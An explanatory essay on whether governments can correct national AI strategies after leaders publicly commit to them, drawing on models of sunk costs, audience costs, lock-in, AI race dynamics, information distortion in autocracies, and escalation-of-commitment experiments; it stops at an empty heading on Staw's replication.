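# Can national AI strategies change course once leaders have publicly committed to them?

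## What a national AI strategy is and what it means to change course

A national AI strategy is a government's declared goals for artificial intelligence (AI), together with the money, rules and institutions meant to achieve them. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued one in July 2017 with targets running to 2030. The White House published an American one in July 2025. Canada's government released its latest, a ten-year plan, in June 2026. The plan emphasizes public trust and technological sovereignty, according to *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Aldane, 2026).

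Governments cannot forecast AI well even a few years ahead, so parts of any national AI strategy will probably turn out to be wrong. By then a president or party leader has usually endorsed the strategy in public, agencies have spent money on it and companies have relied on it. The question of whether a government can still change course at that point is much older than AI, and the evidence comes from formal models, experiments, the histories of other state programmes and the short record of AI policy.

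### What a strategy contains

Most strategies combine targets, spending, rules, institutions and a stated purpose. The Chinese plan, translated by DigiChina as *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), sets a target for the core AI industry to grow to more than 1 trillion RMB by 2030. The State Council also promised public money for basic research, which it hoped would draw in private capital, and created an office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out the plan. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a clearer example of how a strategy deals with rules. It directs the federal budget office to work with all agencies to revise or repeal regulations that unnecessarily hinder AI. Its stated purpose is to win "a race to achieve global dominance", which the White House likens to the space race.

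These parts of a strategy differ in how visibly they can fail. Anyone can check whether a government has met a numerical target by its deadline. China's industry ministry made this easier in December 2017 by issuing a three-year plan with what DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* describes as concrete metrics for progress. A race for dominance has no agreed finish line, so a government can stay in it indefinitely without anyone being able to prove that it has lost.

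A public commitment is a leader's open endorsement of a policy. It makes any later change visible and attributable to that leader. The American plan opens with a signed statement in which President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". If his administration later settles for less, voters and rivals can cite that statement as evidence that he changed course.

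### Changing the goal, the means, the pace or the words

People who argue about whether a government has "changed course" on AI often mean different things, because a government can change its goal, its means or its pace. If Washington gave up seeking dominance and aimed only for reliable access to good models, it would be changing its goal. A change of means keeps the same goal but pursues it differently. For example, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary government review of frontier models (the most capable of their time) before their release, while still telling the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. If Beijing moved its trillion-RMB target from 2030 to 2035 and kept everything else, it would be changing only its pace.

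A strategy's wording can also change. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in China's new five-year plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The increase is a good sign of how highly the leadership now ranks AI, but it does not by itself show that any ministry is acting differently. That would take evidence such as bank lending or state purchases of computing power. The 2017 plan shows the risk of reading too much into official wording, because a reader could quote it as proof either that China would hold its course or that it would adjust. In the plan's final part, the State Council vowed to "carry out the blueprint to the end" and, a few paragraphs later, to strengthen "dynamic adjustment of plans".

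From here on, "course correction" means a change in what a policy does because evidence shows that the policy is failing or harmful. Changes of goal, means or pace can count, but a change of wording alone does not. Governments make most of their corrections without abandoning the policy's goals.

The second half of the definition, the reason for the change, is harder to apply. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The revocation certainly changed what the policy did. But the White House justified it by saying that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is a prediction about the policy rather than a finding that it had failed. By that reasoning, an opponent was replacing the policy, not correcting it. Governments rarely state their motives this explicitly, so in most cases an observer has to infer them from what the government knew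 and when it acted.

### Why AI strategies are likely to contain errors

AI changes faster than government planning cycles. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 predates both the boom in generative AI and the American restrictions on chip exports that began in 2022, as Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out in the DigiChina forum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. A strategy that suits one of these outcomes may be badly wrong for the others.

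Evidence about effects, meanwhile, comes slowly. The same experts describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while one that waits for proof leaves its people exposed. Legal scholars have a related term, the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

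Experts also disagree about the risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities as robust, and the evidence on dangers from future systems as based on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Economists disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate. Ministers can therefore usually find a respectable expert to support either keeping a policy or dropping it.

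Much of the money goes into long-lasting assets such as data centres, which can't be moved if they are built in the wrong place. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in them. In China, local governments met official targets by building unsuitable data centres. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes in the DigiChina forum a race to build, often with little regard for grid capacity or actual demand.

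Rival governments also watch each other. The White House ordered agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects and to keep comparing how fast adversaries adopt AI. China's State Council justified its 2017 plan partly by noting that the major developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy. Each side can take the other's spending as evidence that its own is wise, although the other may be spending for the same reason. If both are wrong, they won't discover the mistake by watching each other, and the first to stop will appear to have conceded.

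### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, steering has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but whole economies depended on the car as it was.

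*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, suggests that the dilemma may be most apparent in AI. It applies to AI strategies as well as to the technology. A government can easily rewrite a plan in the month of its announcement, but it has no results to learn from. Five years later it has results, but the plan is harder to change because agencies, contractors and regions depend on its funding.

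As *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses, Collingridge did not think the situation hopeless. He doubted that better forecasting would help and advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake imposes only small costs, which they can remove quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* explains that, in practice, many small units leave more options open than a few very large ones that depend on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Few national AI strategies would do well by this measure.

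Croy's objection to Collingridge is still a strong one. Keeping a decision correctable costs money, both for monitoring and for maintaining alternatives. Deciding how much to spend requires predicting how bad the errors will be, which Collingridge said was impossible. Croy added that when time is short, as in the race to the moon, a less flexible approach can be just as reasonable, or more so. Supporters of an AI race could make the same argument today.

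The objection is strongest against expensive kinds of flexibility, such as funding several rival technologies at once, and weak against cheap ones, such as a dated target or a scheduled review. Complete ignorance is also rare. Genus and Stirling note that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may be about a whole class of similar decisions, so it can exist before anyone understands the particular technology. A good deal is known about how large state programmes go wrong, even though nobody knows what AI will do by 2035.

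Efforts to control technology since 1980 have also gone better than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that industrial democracies did bring many technological risks under control. Some of the technologies were new but did harm in familiar ways, for example through exhaust gases whose chemistry scientists already understood. In others, such as civil aviation, engineers and regulators built redundant safeguards into the whole system. The article places AI in a harder group of "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many different activities, which makes it hard to identify the risks and write rules for them. An AI strategy has the same difficulty, because one document may cover chip factories, school curricula and weapons, and failure in one is weak evidence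 about the others.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that governments treat AI policies as provisional and have procedures for revision and rollback in place from the start. It also warns that early interventions can set a course that is hard to correct with later regulation.

### When persisting is a mistake

Carrying on with a troubled programme is sometimes right. The test is whether the benefit that one can still expect exceeds the cost that still remains. If *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of success and *C* the remaining cost, a government should continue only if

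*p* × *V* > *C*

Suppose a government has spent 60 billion on a programme to build a national computing network. Finishing it would cost another 40 billion, and success would be worth 120 billion. If the chance of success is 60%, the expected benefit is 72 billion, which is more than the remaining cost, so the programme should continue. If the chance is 30%, the expected benefit is 36 billion and the programme should stop. The break-even chance of success is one in three.

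The calculation leaves out the 60 billion because it is a sunk cost, meaning money or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. Before work began, the government still had the whole 100 billion to spend, so the project would have needed a chance of success above 83% to be worth starting. A government can therefore be right to finish a project that it should not have started. This makes real debates confusing, because ministers tend to argue in the same speech that they have already spent so much, which is a bad reason to continue, and that there is so little left to pay, which is a good one.

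Past spending does matter as evidence. If the first stage cost twice its estimate, the estimate for the rest is probably too low as well. If the remaining cost is 80 billion instead of 40 billion, even a 60% chance of success no longer justifies continuing. Stopping can also cost money. If the remaining cost is 40 billion, cancellation penalties of 10 billion lower the break-even chance of success from 33% to 25%.

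The weak point of the rule is *V*, the value of success. People can at least debate what a computing network is worth, but if the prize is world leadership, a supporter can name almost any sum. If *V* is 1,000 billion, a 4% chance of success is enough to justify continuing. A government that describes its strategy as a race it must win has more or less decided in advance that it will never stop under this rule. The only protection is to settle what would count as success, and what it would be worth, before bad news arrives.

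A public commitment changes none of these figures for the country, but it does change what the leader personally stands to lose by stopping. The best choice for the leader can then differ from the best choice for the country.

### How to tell whether a system can correct itself

Collingridge's definition of an easily corrected decision suggests measuring how soon someone with power over the policy learns of the error, how long they then take to act, how large the change is, and whether it lasts.

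The invented programme shows why the delays matter. Suppose its chance of success has fallen to 30% and the government is spending the last 40 billion at 10 billion a year. After another 4 billion, the remaining cost equals the expected benefit of 36 billion, and from then on finishing is the better choice. Stopping therefore makes sense for less than five months. With a 10% chance of success, the expected benefit is only 12 billion, and stopping makes sense for almost three years. Slow governments can still catch gross errors in time, but they will often act too late on moderate ones and complete them, which will by then be the sensible choice.

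Outsiders find it hard to tell how much of a delay a government spent detecting an error and how much it spent acting on it. When a government says nothing about a failing programme for three years, its leaders may not know it is failing, or they may know and prefer not to change it. Better reporting would help only in the first case.

The size of a change means little unless it is compared with the size of the error. Cutting 5 billion from a programme that has a 10% chance of success changes the policy but corrects little of the error. Frequent change does not prove good judgement either. Stopping the programme while its chance of success was still 60% would have given up an expected gain of 32 billion. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, remarks in the DigiChina forum that sharp swings in Chinese regulation have frightened investors and entrepreneurs.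 A fair assessment has to count both the sound policies a government dropped and the bad ones it kept.

It is usually not clear whether a correction will last until the next budget, election or five-year plan. Agencies that lose a programme often propose it again under another name, and if the money comes back within two years, the government has only paused the programme.

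## Models of why leaders persist or never hear the bad news

A leader may keep a failing AI programme going because the leader would lose something by stopping, or because nobody has told the leader that it is failing. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of both situations, in which they specify what each person wants and knows and then work out what that person would do. These models can't forecast a particular cabinet decision, but they show which assumptions are enough to produce persistence and what else should be true if those assumptions hold. Most of them come from the study of wars, company managers and dictatorships, and only the race models are about AI.

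### Gambling to stay in office

A leader gambles for resurrection by continuing a policy that will probably fail, because only its unlikely success would keep the leader in office. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applied the idea to military intervention, where a head of state knows far more than the public about how the war is going. The public controls leaders mainly by removing those who fail. But a leader who already expects to lose office over a lost war has little more to lose from another year of fighting, and might still win.

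The invented computing network described earlier has 40 billion still to spend and a 30% chance of success. The government should cancel it, because the public can expect to lose 4 billion if it continues. If a leader who admits failure has a 20% chance of keeping office, and one who continues keeps office if the network works and loses it otherwise, then continuing raises the leader's chance to 30%. A leader who cares only about office will therefore continue, gaining ten percentage points at an expected loss to the public of 4 billion.

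This leader benefits from continuing if the chance of success is above 20%, and the public benefits if it is above 33%, so they disagree only about programmes in between. If the chance fell to 10%, the leader would cancel too. Harsher voters widen the disagreement. If admitting failure leaves the leader only a 5% chance of staying in office, the leader continues even at a 10% chance of success, and the public expects to lose 28 billion. Voters can also be too lenient. A leader who has a 50% chance of staying in office after a cancellation will drop a network with a 40% chance of success, which the country should finish. The leader's incentives match the public's only if a leader who cancels has a one-in-three chance of staying in office.

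The leader may not have to hide the truth for long, because within five months finishing will be better for the public too. The example also assumes that voters know the outcome before they vote. At 10 billion a year, the network will take four more years to finish. If the election is in two years, voters will be judging an unfinished programme, and the leader's odds if they continue may be much better than 30%.

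### Reversal as an admission of poor judgement

The example assumes that voters punish leaders who admit failure. Reputation models explain why sensible voters might do so. Suppose half of all leaders are good judges, whose policies work 80% of the time, and the other half's policies work 40% of the time. When a policy fails, voters should lower the chance they assign to the leader being a good judge from 50% to 25%. If the leader can keep voters from learning of the failure, their estimate stays at 50%.

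Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager makes overly large changes, because bold moves suggest good information. Later the manager becomes too reluctant to change course, because a large change would suggest that the earlier decisions rested on poor information. In the model, the wish to look competent is enough to produce both behaviours, even without a special reward structure.

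*Policy Gambles* (Majumdar and Mukand, 2004) models a similar sequence within a term of office. Early in its term, a government that cares about its reputation tends to choose policies that are too cautious or too radical, and it may launch one that both it and the voters know is unlikely to work. Late in its term, it tends to persist even when the evidence of failure is public, because voters can't see everything the government knows. Scrapping the policy would confirm that its private information is bad too, while carrying on leaves open the possibility that it knows something encouraging.

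In other versions of the argument, leaders are even more rigid. In a model by the economist Dur, a policy maker who cares enough about re-election never repeals a policy. Kundu (2016), in *Policy Reputation and Political Accountability*, found that politicians who worry about their policy's reputation work harder, which is good for voters. But they also keep inefficient policies, even when they could change them with almost no difficulty. So making a policy easy to change is not enough if the leader's reputation depends on it.

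The economists Bhaskar and Thomas introduce their study of persistence with Margaret Thatcher's line from October 1980, "The lady's not for turning." Unemployment had passed two million, and critics wanted her to drop her monetary policy. Nobody could tell from the speech whether she was protecting her reputation or had good reasons to expect the policy to work, because a leader in either position would say much the same thing.

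If reputation is the obstacle, a successor who had no part in choosing the strategy should find it easy to cancel. The original leader should also find it easier to reverse course after an unforeseeable event, such as a sudden fall in the price of computing, because a failure with that kind of cause is weak evidence of bad judgement. These events are common in AI, so reputation may be less of an obstacle in AI policy than in, say, railway building.

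### Audience costs

Voters may also punish a leader simply for backing down from a public commitment, whatever they think of the leader's judgement or the policy's merits. The support lost this way is called an audience cost.

The theory comes from Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In the model, two states confront each other in public, and at each moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and loses more the longer the confrontation has gone on. The side whose domestic audience would punish retreat more is always less likely to back down. Observable military strength has no direct effect on which side gives way once the crisis has begun. Fearon expected the side with the stronger audience to be the democracy. He saw this as an advantage, because the other side can more easily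 believe a threat if withdrawing it would lose the leader support at home.

The same feature makes a mistaken commitment harder to correct. Suppose the leader has a 30% chance of keeping office if the computing network continues. Cancelling it would leave a 40% chance if the leader had never endorsed it in public, but only a 20% chance after a series of speeches, so the audience cost is 20 points. The leader would have cancelled the network had it not been for the speeches, but now continues with it.

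A leader who backs down may lose support compared with one who never made the promise, or compared with one who keeps it. Once a leader has made the promise, only the second comparison matters, because the remaining choice is whether to keep it or break it. That loss could be small, because voters who dislike broken promises may dislike an expensive failure just as much.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that leaders may even welcome the constraint. In their model, a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes, because those costs commit it to standing firm, which pushes the opponent to back down. A leader might announce an AI race for the same reason, but this works only if an opponent is watching. A plan to put AI in hospitals has no such opponent, so a leader gains little by making it hard to abandon. The White House's language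 of a race for dominance brings an AI strategy much closer to the situation Fearon described.

### Lock-in and organised beneficiaries

Other people's choices can make a policy hard to leave, even for a leader who has nothing to fear from voters. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows how this can happen when two technologies, A and B, each become more useful as more people adopt them. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each takes whichever is better for them at the time.

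Suppose people who prefer technology A get 10 points from A and 4 from technology B, plus one point for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. They choose A until B is more than six adopters ahead. After that they choose B too, and A never gains another user. A chance run of early adopters who prefer B can cause this, even if A would have served people better in the end.

The longer a government waits to reverse the outcome, the more it has to pay. When B leads by ten, a subsidy of just over 4 points wins back the people who naturally prefer A. When B leads by 50, the same people need more than 44 points and everyone else needs more than 56. The later journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make the lock-in worse.

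Two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, objected that avoidable lock-in should be rare. They argued that investors can see when a neglected option is better in the long run, and that patents and capital markets let them profit from backing it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, replied that this argument does not carry over to politics, whatever its merits for markets. Nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for one. Competition between institutions is weak, politicians focus on the short term, and most constitutions are designed to make the status quo hard to change. The winners of one political contest can also use public authority to strengthen their position for the next.

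Organised beneficiaries can help keep a losing programme going. If 40 million taxpayers share the expected loss of 4 billion on the computing network, each loses 100. If a hundred contractors share the remaining 40 billion of spending, each receives 400 million. The contractors will pay people to defend the programme, and most taxpayers won't notice there is anything to oppose.

However, some lock-in is a good reason to continue. If universities and companies have rebuilt their work around the network, the decision should take into account what they would lose if it closed. The contractors' lost profits mostly shouldn't count, because the money would go to someone else. Ministers will hear both arguments from the same lobbyists. Unlike a leader's reputation, lock-in remains after the leader leaves, so a new government will face much the same resistance as the old one.

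### Races in which neither side slows first

A rival can also keep a leader in a harmful policy, even if everyone at home would accept a change. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between zero and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between zero and one. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. The enmity *e* measures how much each team minds a rival's success, from zero (not at all) to one (as much as a disaster).

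Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Each then weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher chance of causing a disaster if it does win. With *n* teams, the two balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than one. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, safety is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams the figure is 80%. If the two teams have only half as much enmity, it drops to zero.

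In this model, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when the two bitter rivals know their own abilities, whether or not they also know each other's. Both teams already understand their position, so explaining the danger to them again would not help.

These teams choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any moment. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leading firm pauses until safety research catches up. At intermediate risk, both racing and pausing can be equilibria, so identical rivals may race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other.

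In the simplest case, where the risk does not grow with the distance from safety, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing once the yearly hazard exceeds

(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at 60% of maximum speed, the cutoff is a hazard of 4% a year. Above that cutoff, two firms may still race even though both would prefer that neither did.

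A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows why stopping a race is harder than not starting one. Each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players earn 59 points each. A player who turns unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 if no disaster follows, so turning unsafe is worthwhile as long as the risk of disaster is below 51.5%. Two unsafe players earn 68 each if they escape disaster, but one who turns safe alone earns only 5.4, so turning back alone is not worthwhile until the risk exceeds 92.1%. At a risk of 60%, two players who are already racing would continue, even though the same risk would have kept them from starting.

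In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, knowing more about rivals raises the danger, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, secrecy raises it, because a firm that hides its latest systems can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The second model seems closer to the position of governments, which can change speed many times and watch each other as they do. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-making firms, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

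### Rulers who cannot trust what they hear

Other models describe leaders who would change course if they knew the truth. The best known is the dictator's dilemma (Wintrobe, 1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. Wintrobe (2001) concluded that dictators cannot stay in power by repression alone.

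*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a formal model. A popular ruler always sees public support. An unpopular one sees it only some of the time, but more often as repression increases, because more people pretend to support him. Suppose a ruler initially thinks there is a 40% chance that he is popular. If an unpopular ruler would see support 10% of the time, then seeing it raises his estimate to 87%. If an unpopular ruler would see it 90% of the time, his estimate rises only to 43%, so he learns almost nothing from it.

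He must then either spend resources on security forces that he may not need or trust the crowd and risk losing power to a threat that he failed to see. Very repressive rulers call out the forces because they can do so with few resources, and mildly repressive ones can believe what they see. Rulers in between sometimes take the risk of trusting the crowd. Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania did so in December 1989, when his officials assembled people in central Bucharest to hear him condemn unrest. The crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. Gehlbach and colleagues show that a ruler can ease the problem by holding partly rigged elections, provided that he could actually lose them.

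This model is about a ruler's popularity. Applying it to an AI strategy means assuming that officials hide failing programmes for the same reasons that citizens hide discontent. That is plausible, but a ruler has more ways to check on a programme than on private opinions, such as sending inspectors to count idle servers. If the model does carry over, it should apply best to goals that are hard to measure, such as leadership in AI research, and least to those that are easy to count, such as the number of data centres.

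### Loyal advisers and frightened experts

Fear affects who gets to advise a ruler as well as what advisers say. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin model a ruler whose adviser might betray him. A competent adviser is better at recognising threats to the ruler, and therefore at judging when a plot would succeed. A ruler who feels vulnerable may therefore prefer a mediocre one. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin called it a "toy model", which shows roughly how things work but is of little use for exact forecasts.

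In an invented example, a competent adviser spots a failing policy 90% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a coup, while a mediocre one spots it half the time and carries a 2% risk. If 30% of policies fail and an unnoticed failure adds ten percentage points to the ruler's risk of losing power, the total risk of losing power is 10.3% with the competent adviser and 3.5% with the mediocre one. The ruler is safer with the mediocre adviser, but the country then has a 15% chance of living with an undetected failure instead of 3%.

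*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) gives a different reason for the trade-off. Advisers choose how loyal to be, and those able enough to do well under the next ruler have less reason to defend the present one. Both models imply that secure rulers can risk appointing better advisers, so leaders in a centralised system may hear more bad news in calm years than during a power struggle.

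Appointing good people may not be enough either. In *Rulers and Generals*, Kedziora and Stone (2009) try to explain why democracies win wars more often, faster and at lower cost. In their model, a ruler uses battles to judge how competent his generals are. An autocrat cannot credibly promise how he will treat a general afterwards, so the general does not use his expertise. The equivalent in AI policy would be a skilled engineer who knows that a chip programme is going wrong but follows the plan anyway.

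### How bad news fades on the way up

Nobody has to be terrified for a leader to stay ignorant. Suppose a report on a failing programme has to pass through five levels of officials, from the project site to the head of government, and each level passes on bad news with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Each official is honest four times out of five, and the leader still hears of only a third of the failures.

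The leader can only partly allow for this. Suppose the programme has a 30% chance of failing and officials never raise false alarms. Hearing nothing lowers the chance of failure only to about 22%, compared with about 8% if reports passed through a single level. Even a leader who understands the chain will therefore remain unsure, and one who takes silence as proof of success will badly overrate the programme.

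Waiting for more reports may not help. An official who kept bad news out of the first report usually has even more reason to keep it out of the second, since it would reveal that the first was false. If the same people block bad news every year, the leader learns no more from four years without it than from one. If instead each year's bad news had an independent chance of reaching the leader, then after four years without any, the leader could put the chance of failure at about 8%.

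A leader who intends to continue anyway may also prefer not to hear bad news. A programme is easier to defend in public when there is no damaging memo on file, and officials learn quickly which reports nobody wants. The two kinds of persistence can therefore reinforce each other, because a leader's interest in continuing can lower the 0.8 at every level below.

### Where the models disagree about elected and unelected leaders

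Elected leaders should be slower than rulers of centralised systems to correct their policies if audience costs are the main obstacle, and faster if information distortion is. Both obstacles could also operate at once. Suppose an elected government learns of a failure after six months and takes 30 more to act, while a centralised one learns after 30 months and acts within six. Each takes three years, so comparing only the totals would show no difference.

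Telling these explanations apart requires knowing when the leader learned the bad news, which minutes, briefing papers and leaked memos can sometimes establish. A long delay after that date suggests that the leader had a reason not to act. If the news took a long time to arrive and the leader then reversed quickly, that suggests it was distorted before it reached them.

Audience costs should make programmes that a leader publicly endorsed last longer than ones the leader did not. Distorted reporting predicts the same thing, because officials will be more afraid to report that a leader's favourite project is failing. Comparing the two groups of programmes therefore can't distinguish between these explanations without the date the bad news reached the leader.

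A change of leader is a better test. If promises or reputation were the obstacle, a successor who made no promises and did not choose the policy should correct it soon after taking office. If officials were distorting or withholding bad news, the successor inherits those officials and should do no better until the news arrives by another route. A policy sustained by its beneficiaries or by competition with a foreign rival should also survive the change, even when the new leader knows it is failing.

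Regime type is also a crude proxy for audience costs and for the distortion of bad news on its way to the leader. An autocrat whose party colleagues can combine against him has an audience too, and an elected president relies on a long chain of officials who may distort what they report. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimate audience costs separately for each country instead of assuming that democracies have high ones. A similar approach to distortion would count the levels between a project and the leader and measure how often bad news gets past each one.

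## Laboratory experiments on persisting and stopping

In the models above, leaders persist because they gain from it or because nobody has told them the truth. Psychologists have looked for another cause that would affect even a person with accurate figures and no office to lose. They study escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action than its prospects justify because of what one has already put in or said. In the laboratory, unlike in government, experimenters can test for this by choosing at random who is responsible for an earlier decision.

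### Staw's two divisions

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw published the best-known of these experiments in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. About 240 business students read a case about a company with falling earnings. Its directors had decided to put an extra $10 million of research money into one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Half of the students looked at past financial results, chose a division and briefly wrote their reasons. The other half learned that another executive had already chosen.

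The scenario then moved ahead five years. Staw told half of the students in each group that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and told the rest the opposite. Every student then divided a further $20 million between the two divisions. Staw measured how much of this went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

Students who had chosen a failing division gave it an average of $13 million, rounded to the nearest million, while students who had inherited one gave it $9 million. When the division had recovered, students who had chosen it gave an average of $9 million and those who had inherited it gave $8 million.

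The evidence of escalation is the gap between $13 million and $9 million, because both groups had the same figures about a failing division and differed only in who had made the first choice. Giving $13 million to a failing division is not in itself a mistake, since the students did not know what either division would earn from more research, and a struggling division may need it more than a healthy one.

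Part of that gap could come from students' preferences between the divisions. Students who chose for themselves picked the division they liked better, while another executive's choice would match a student's preference only about half the time. If everyone gave $13 million to the division they preferred and $5 million to the other, the previously chosen division would get an average of $13 million from the first group and $9 million from the second, without anyone defending a past decision. But the same $4 million gap should then have appeared after good results, and Staw found a gap of about $1 million there. Preferences can explain the whole pattern only if they matter mainly when a division is doing badly.

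Staw and Ross (1978) used a setting closer to public policy, in which participants played a World Bank decision-maker whose project suffers a financial setback. They varied the explanation for the setback and whether the participant had previously experienced success or failure. Their results suggested that people process information differently after a failure than after a success, which may explain differences in how committed they stay to a policy. A minister whose last programme failed might therefore read the same report on a new one differently from a minister with a good record.

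### Money already spent

In November 1981 two American senators defended a canal project, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, by citing the money already spent on it. One said that ending a project with $1.1 billion invested would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quoted the senators and ran ten experiments to test whether students reason the same way.

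In one scenario, the president of an airline company has invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar can't detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival starts selling one that is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish the plane. In another group, where no money had been spent yet, only 10 of 60 would spend $1 million on the same idea.

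People might have rejected the second version because a $1 million plane sounds worse than a $10 million one, so Arkes and Blumer repeated it with a price of $10 million. Again 10 of 60 said yes. But the higher remaining cost gave this group a good reason to say no, since they would have to pay $10 million for a plane that the first group could finish for about a tenth of that. Still, the sunk cost explains the results of both versions, while a sceptic would need a different explanation for each.

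Students who had already invested also rated the plane's chance of financial success higher, at 41% on average against 34% among those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led to the spending or the other way round. Either way, it weakens the earlier test of whether to continue, because that test often relies on the ministry's own estimate of the chance of success. The invented computing network breaks even at a one-in-three chance, so overestimating by seven points would make a real chance of 30% look good enough to finish.

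The airline experiment used imaginary money, but Arkes and Blumer also ran a test with real money. They sold season tickets at a university theatre, some at the full price of $15 and some at a random discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets each, and those with either discount used 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably. The evidence is weaker than one might expect from such a famous study, because each group had fewer than 20 people, the differences were significant only on a one-sided test, and the $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one. The effect faded over the season, but it would have no such chance to fade in a state programme that gets new money every year.

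Knowing about sunk costs did not seem to help people ignore them. In another scenario, students imagined they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. They should have chosen Wisconsin, but 33 of 61 (54%) chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer later asked the same question of economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester in lectures and their textbook. A third of them chose Michigan, about the same proportion as among psychology students, whether or not those students had taken economics. All three groups chose Michigan less often than the original students, so the answers varied more between samples than with training.

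The ski question also probably measures more than sunk cost. When students imagined winning both trips from a radio station, and so paying for neither, 44 of 86 still chose Michigan. Some may have taken its higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite what the question said about their own tastes.

Arkes and Blumer thought that people persist mainly because stopping would make the earlier spending look wasteful. The same worry can stop people from buying something better. They asked students to imagine running a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. 77% said they would buy it if the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, but only 53% would if it had just spent that money on a new press of its own, although the proportional gain in speed was the same. A government that has just built its own data centres could turn down cheaper computing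 for the same reason.

Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, used a cleaner test. Participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for one that was better in every respect. Still, 23% refused, so the sunk cost bias is real, though most participants did not show it. About a third of the effect came from the general tendency to value things more once one owns them.

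### Whether Staw's result holds up

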